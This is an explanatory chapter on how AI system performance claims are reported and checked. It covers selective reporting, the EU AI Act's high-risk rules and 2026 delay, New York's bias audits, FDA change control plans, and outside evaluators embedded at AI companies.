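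Another way is to leave out the denominator. The invented hospital could announce that its alert had caught 896 cases of sepsis without mentioning the 104 it missed or the number of false alarms. Missing denominators can also make a system look worse than it is. A headline about 183 injury crashes involving Waymo's cars would sound alarming to a reader who didn't know how far the cars had driven. A report of a test that found no failures also needs to include the number of cases tested.

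Averages can also hide what happens to small groups. Group A has 80% of the sepsis cases, so the alert's overall miss rate would still be 10.4% if it missed 6% of cases in group A and 28% in group B:

0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 28% = 10.4%

Waymo's overall figure for injury crashes also combines types of crash with very different reductions. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of the 183 injury crashes. The published counts don't show how often the Waymo was hit from behind and how often it hit the car in front, and those would need different remedies. Because Waymo publishes both reductions, readers can at least see that rear-end crashes need explaining.

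Developers can make selective reporting harder by publishing their measures, definitions and groups before they see the results, and then reporting the results for all of them. Waymo says it similarly publishes its benchmarks and methods first, and makes each comparison once it expects to have enough miles for a clear answer. Before switching the alert on, the invented hospital could promise to publish the number of sepsis cases, misses and false alarms in each group every six months.

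## Giving evidence to regulators and outside evaluators

Anyone who reads the hypothetical hospital's published figures has to trust that it counted honestly. A regulator can ask for the records behind the figures, and a few outside evaluators now work inside AI companies with access to unpublished results. How much either can find out depends on the law or contract that gives them access.

### What the EU requires

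The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It bans some uses of AI, and most of its other requirements apply to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples of these, including software that scores exams, sorts CVs or rates borrowers, and AI used as a safety component in a product such as a surgical robot. The invented sepsis alert would probably be high-risk too, because it is medical software that needs an outside check before sale.

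The European Commission's *Article 9* requires developers of such systems to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible, add safeguards against the rest, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Freedom from discrimination is a fundamental right, so this process covers both safety and fairness. Developers must also test their systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The alert's limits on miss rates, each with its δ, fit that description well. But the Act doesn't set the thresholds, so a developer who allowed the alert to miss 30% of cases could follow the same steps, and a regulator would then have to argue that 30% is too high.

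The European Commission's *Article 10* requires the data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative", including for the groups on whom the system will be used. Developers must also examine the data for biases that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination, take measures against those biases, and identify gaps in it. A representative sample can still be too small, as with the alert's 200 cases from group B.

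The European Commission's *Article 15* covers accuracy, robustness (how well the system copes with errors and faults) and cybersecurity. Developers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions. If the system keeps learning while in use, they must also guard against feedback loops. For example, if an alert goes off more often for group A, that group gets more blood tests and so more diagnoses. The next version may learn from those diagnoses to alert even more often for group A.

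The EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which is hard to turn into a test. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) try to connect such legal terms with the ones machine-learning researchers use. The Act's rule on instructions is also loose, because it requires results for specific groups only "when appropriate".

All this goes into technical documentation, which must show that the system complies. It covers the design, the data, the test results and the plan for monitoring. An assurance case would be a sensible way to organise it, but the Act doesn't require one.

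### Where developers assess themselves

Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Some systems need a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to do such checks. The European Commission's *Article 43* and the 2026 amendment set out who does the checking:

| Type of system | Who checks it before sale |
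|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit, policing and most other stand-alone uses | The developer |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The developer or a notified body if the developer has fully applied official standards; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body |

In a self-assessment, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the developer checks its own quality management system, compares its documentation with the Act's requirements, and verifies that its design process matches that documentation. A company can therefore put CV-sorting software on the market without any outsider having seen the results for women or ethnic minorities.

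Self-assessment is a weak safeguard for the uses where unfairness is a main worry. However, Europe may not have enough qualified notified bodies to check every hiring tool. The Commission can extend outside checks to these systems later, but it must consider how well self-assessment has worked and how much capacity the notified bodies have.

A developer who substantially modifies a system must repeat the assessment. If the system continues to learn, however, changes that the developer described in advance and the first assessment covered do not require a new one.

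### After the sale

Developers must also monitor their systems in use, following a written plan. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for these plans.

The European Commission's *Article 73* sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. Developers have at most 15 days after learning of an incident, 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They may send an incomplete report first. They must also tell the authorities before making any change to the system, including a fix, that could affect the investigation.

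For medical devices, these AI Act reports cover only breaches of fundamental rights, because medical-device law has its own rules for reporting injuries and deaths. If the alert missed a patient who then died, the developers would report the death under device law. They would report unlawful discrimination against group B under the AI Act, but it would be unclear when the 15 days started, because a gap between groups emerges only over months of counting. The hospital could avoid arguments about this by deciding in advance to treat the monitoring alarm as the moment it became aware.

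The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on incident reports by 2 August 2025. It published a draft with a reporting template on 26 September, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*.

### The delay and the missing standards

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed them a few days before the first were due:

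| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the whole type and model, so a company that sells one unit in time can keep selling identical ones. This could discourage improvements. If a vendor discovers that its hiring tool treats older applicants badly, redesigning the tool would bring it under the full rules. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. New public-sector systems probably have to comply on the ordinary dates, because the 2030 deadline is part of the rule on systems already in use, although the law firm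 Cooley presents it as the deadline for all public-sector systems.

The main argument for the delay is that technical standards were late. A developer who follows a harmonised standard, written by European standards bodies at the European Commission's request, can benefit from a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

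The quality management standard, EN 18286:2026, reached that stage on 14 October 2026 (Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). It covers how a company organises its work, so following it wouldn't show that the sepsis alert misses few patients. The risk management standard was still a draft in May, when the standards bodies sent it to their members for comment (CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026)).

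To save time, the standards bodies decided in October 2025 that a standard could skip its final vote if the consultation on the draft went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as exceptional and temporary. If the vote is skipped, comments from the consultation will have to wait for the next version, so a developer could gain the presumption of conformity by following a standard with known faults.

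The European Parliament and Council also point out that national authorities were not ready and that keeping the original date would have raised costs unnecessarily. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only delays those demands. Another objection is that the protection will come too late for someone whom a hiring tool unfairly rejects in 2027, and that the exemption for existing systems could postpone it much further.

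The lack of standards is a good reason to delay the formal assessment but a weaker reason to delay testing, since a company can count its system's errors in each group without a European standard. The EU could have kept the original date for the bias checks and postponed the rest.

### Using sensitive data to look for bias

Fairness tests need data on group membership, but European data protection law generally prohibits using data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation unless an exception applies. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) analysed the exception in the original AI Act, which was open only to developers of high-risk systems.

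The amendment replaces it with Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems and the developers and users of other AI systems and models. A hospital that has bought an alert can now rely on Article 4a to run its own bias checks on the alert. Lawmakers put the new rule in a part of the Act that already applies, so developers can start looking for bias before the postponed duties begin.

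Developers may use sensitive data to correct bias only when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must pseudonymise the data, control and record who sees them, keep them from other parties, and delete them once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. The Commission had proposed a looser test of necessity. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection bodies objected in January 2026, and lawmakers restored the requirement that the use be strictly necessary.

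These safeguards protect patients but make the results harder to check. If the developers can't share group B's records with other parties, a university team can't use this exception to get them and repeat the test. If the developers delete the group labels after fixing a gap, neither they nor a regulator can later recount the misses by group. The hospital could reduce the problem by keeping the number of cases and misses for each group and model version. These counts wouldn't identify anyone if the groups are large enough.

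Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that Article 4a also doesn't require anyone to look for bias in systems that aren't high-risk. If a hospital never collected ethnicity data, Article 4a doesn't make that data available.

### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is much narrower. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit, and notify candidates who live in the city.

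The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations of the two:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

Suppose a tool passes 30% of men (180 of 600) and 22% of women (88 of 400) to the next stage. The women's impact ratio is 22/30, or 0.73. Under the four-fifths rule in US federal guidelines from 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law requires employers to publish the ratio but doesn't require them to reach 0.8, so this employer could keep using the tool.

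The ratio can be misleading in both directions. In a smaller company with 60 male and 40 female applicants, a tool that selects 27% of each group on average would produce a ratio below 0.8 about half the time by chance. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If 250 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women do so, the ratio is 1, even if the employer interviews only the top 50 applicants and 40 of them are men.

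Like demographic parity, the ratio uses only selection rates, so it can't show whether the tool rejects qualified people from one group more often than from another.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, New York City's Local Law 144, because it covers only tools that largely determine an employment decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool qualifies. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has wrongly decided that the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it.

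*Enforcement of Local Law 144*, an audit published by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025, found that the city department responsible for enforcement had received only two complaints in two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Enforcement that relies on complaints works poorly here because rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved.

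### Approving changes before they happen

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve future changes to a medical device along with the device itself. Congress gave it this power in December 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI two years later. A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with three parts: the changes it intends to make, the method for making and testing each one, and an assessment of the risks and benefits. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

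For the sepsis alert, a plan might allow the developers to retrain the model each year on recent patients. They would have to test the retrained model on at least 500 new cases from each group, and could install it only if both miss rates stayed within fixed limits. Extending the alert to children's wards would fall outside the plan and need a new application.

Such a plan makes it harder for the manufacturer to choose a convenient test after seeing the results. It can also prevent a gradual decline over many updates, if the limits are set relative to the original version. Its weakness is that the FDA approves the procedure before anyone knows the results, and the manufacturer then decides whether each update has passed. The agency may not see the figures unless it asks for them or inspects the company.

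The EU's exception for changes described in advance works similarly. Manufacturers in the US can already use these plans, but the corresponding EU rule for medical devices doesn't apply until August 2028.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Companies don't need approval from any US agency to release a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models. Instead, they have begun to give outside evaluators access on terms they negotiate themselves.

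In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, compares the six to bank examiners who work inside the bank they supervise. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

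In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

METR's first results show what evaluators can learn from this kind of access. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, it used internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which an outsider with only the published report could hardly have established.

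Readers can't check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That is a reasonable concern, and the redactions didn't stop METR from publishing an unwelcome conclusion, but the public now has to rely on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. A good compromise would be to show the full evidence to a regulator or a second evaluator, who could then say publicly whether it supports the conclusion.

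Delays can also make a report less useful. Companies replace their models every few months, so a report published three months late may describe a model that few people still use.

Unlike METR, bank examiners have a legal right to enter a bank, and the bank can't end their access over a report it dislikes. METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to soften its findings, even if nobody asks it to.

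Payment raises the same worry. METR has said that companies didn't pay for earlier evaluations, though they provided free access to models and computing credits. Goodfire's investors include Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, which could bias Goodfire against OpenAI. A rule against taking any payment from developers would be hard to apply everywhere, because New York's auditors and Europe's notified bodies depend on fees from the companies they check.

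Who chooses the evaluator probably matters more than who pays. A developer of a biometric system in the EU can pick any notified body, and may prefer a lenient one. For some systems built on general-purpose models, the amended AI Act requires the developer to pay the notified body but makes the Commission responsible for assigning the work. This removes much of the notified body's incentive to please the developer.

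### How a regulator can test a claim

Suppose the hospital tells a regulator that its alert misses at most 15% of cases in group B. The regulator could start with the raw data and recount the misses. It should draw its sample from the hospital's own list of patients, because a file from the developers wouldn't include anyone they had left out. If the developers have omitted or mislabelled 5% of the cases, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them:

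1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 95%

The regulator could also rerun the alert on the same records. This would reveal a mistake in the calculation, or that the original test used a different version of the alert from the one on the wards. Any wrong diagnoses in the records would remain undetected, since the rerun would use them too.

New cases from another hospital provide a more independent test. With 100 cases, the regulator might reject the claim if the alert misses 22 or more. An alert that really misses 15% of cases would fail this test only about 4% of the time, while one that misses 25% would fail 79% of the time. But an alert that misses 18% would fail less than 20% of the time, so a test of this size is mainly useful for finding large faults.

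None of these methods would show that the developers had tried ten models on the same test data and reported the one that passed. The regulator would have to inspect the development records and question the staff to find this out.

These are the main ways in which each kind of outsider can check a claim:

| Who is checking | Raw data | Rerunning the system | New tests | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
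| EU authorities | Full access to documents and datasets | Yes, with source code as a last resort | Yes | Yes |
| New York's bias auditors | Whatever the employer or vendor supplies | Not required | Only if past data are insufficient | No |
| The FDA | Can ask the manufacturer | Mostly relies on the manufacturer | Mostly relies on the manufacturer | Yes |
| METR at Anthropic | Much internal data | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement |
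| OpenAI's four evaluators | Within the agreed scope | Within the agreed scope | Within the agreed scope | Within the agreed scope |

The EU's authorities will have the strongest powers over high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, they can demand the training and test data, remotely if necessary. They can get the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted other methods or found them insufficient. Bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documents through these authorities, and can ask them to arrange a test if the documents aren't enough.

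The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions such as medical devices. It can enter offices, copy records, question staff, bring in independent experts and order a company to keep its data. A company that refuses to cooperate can face penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. Since August 2026, the AI Office has also been able to enforce the separate rules for general-purpose models, including by evaluating the models itself. It could therefore examine evidence that a company has redacted from a published report.

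The AI Office will need skilled staff to use these powers. The amended Act requires the EU to give the Office adequate resources, but leaves the amount to the ordinary budget process.
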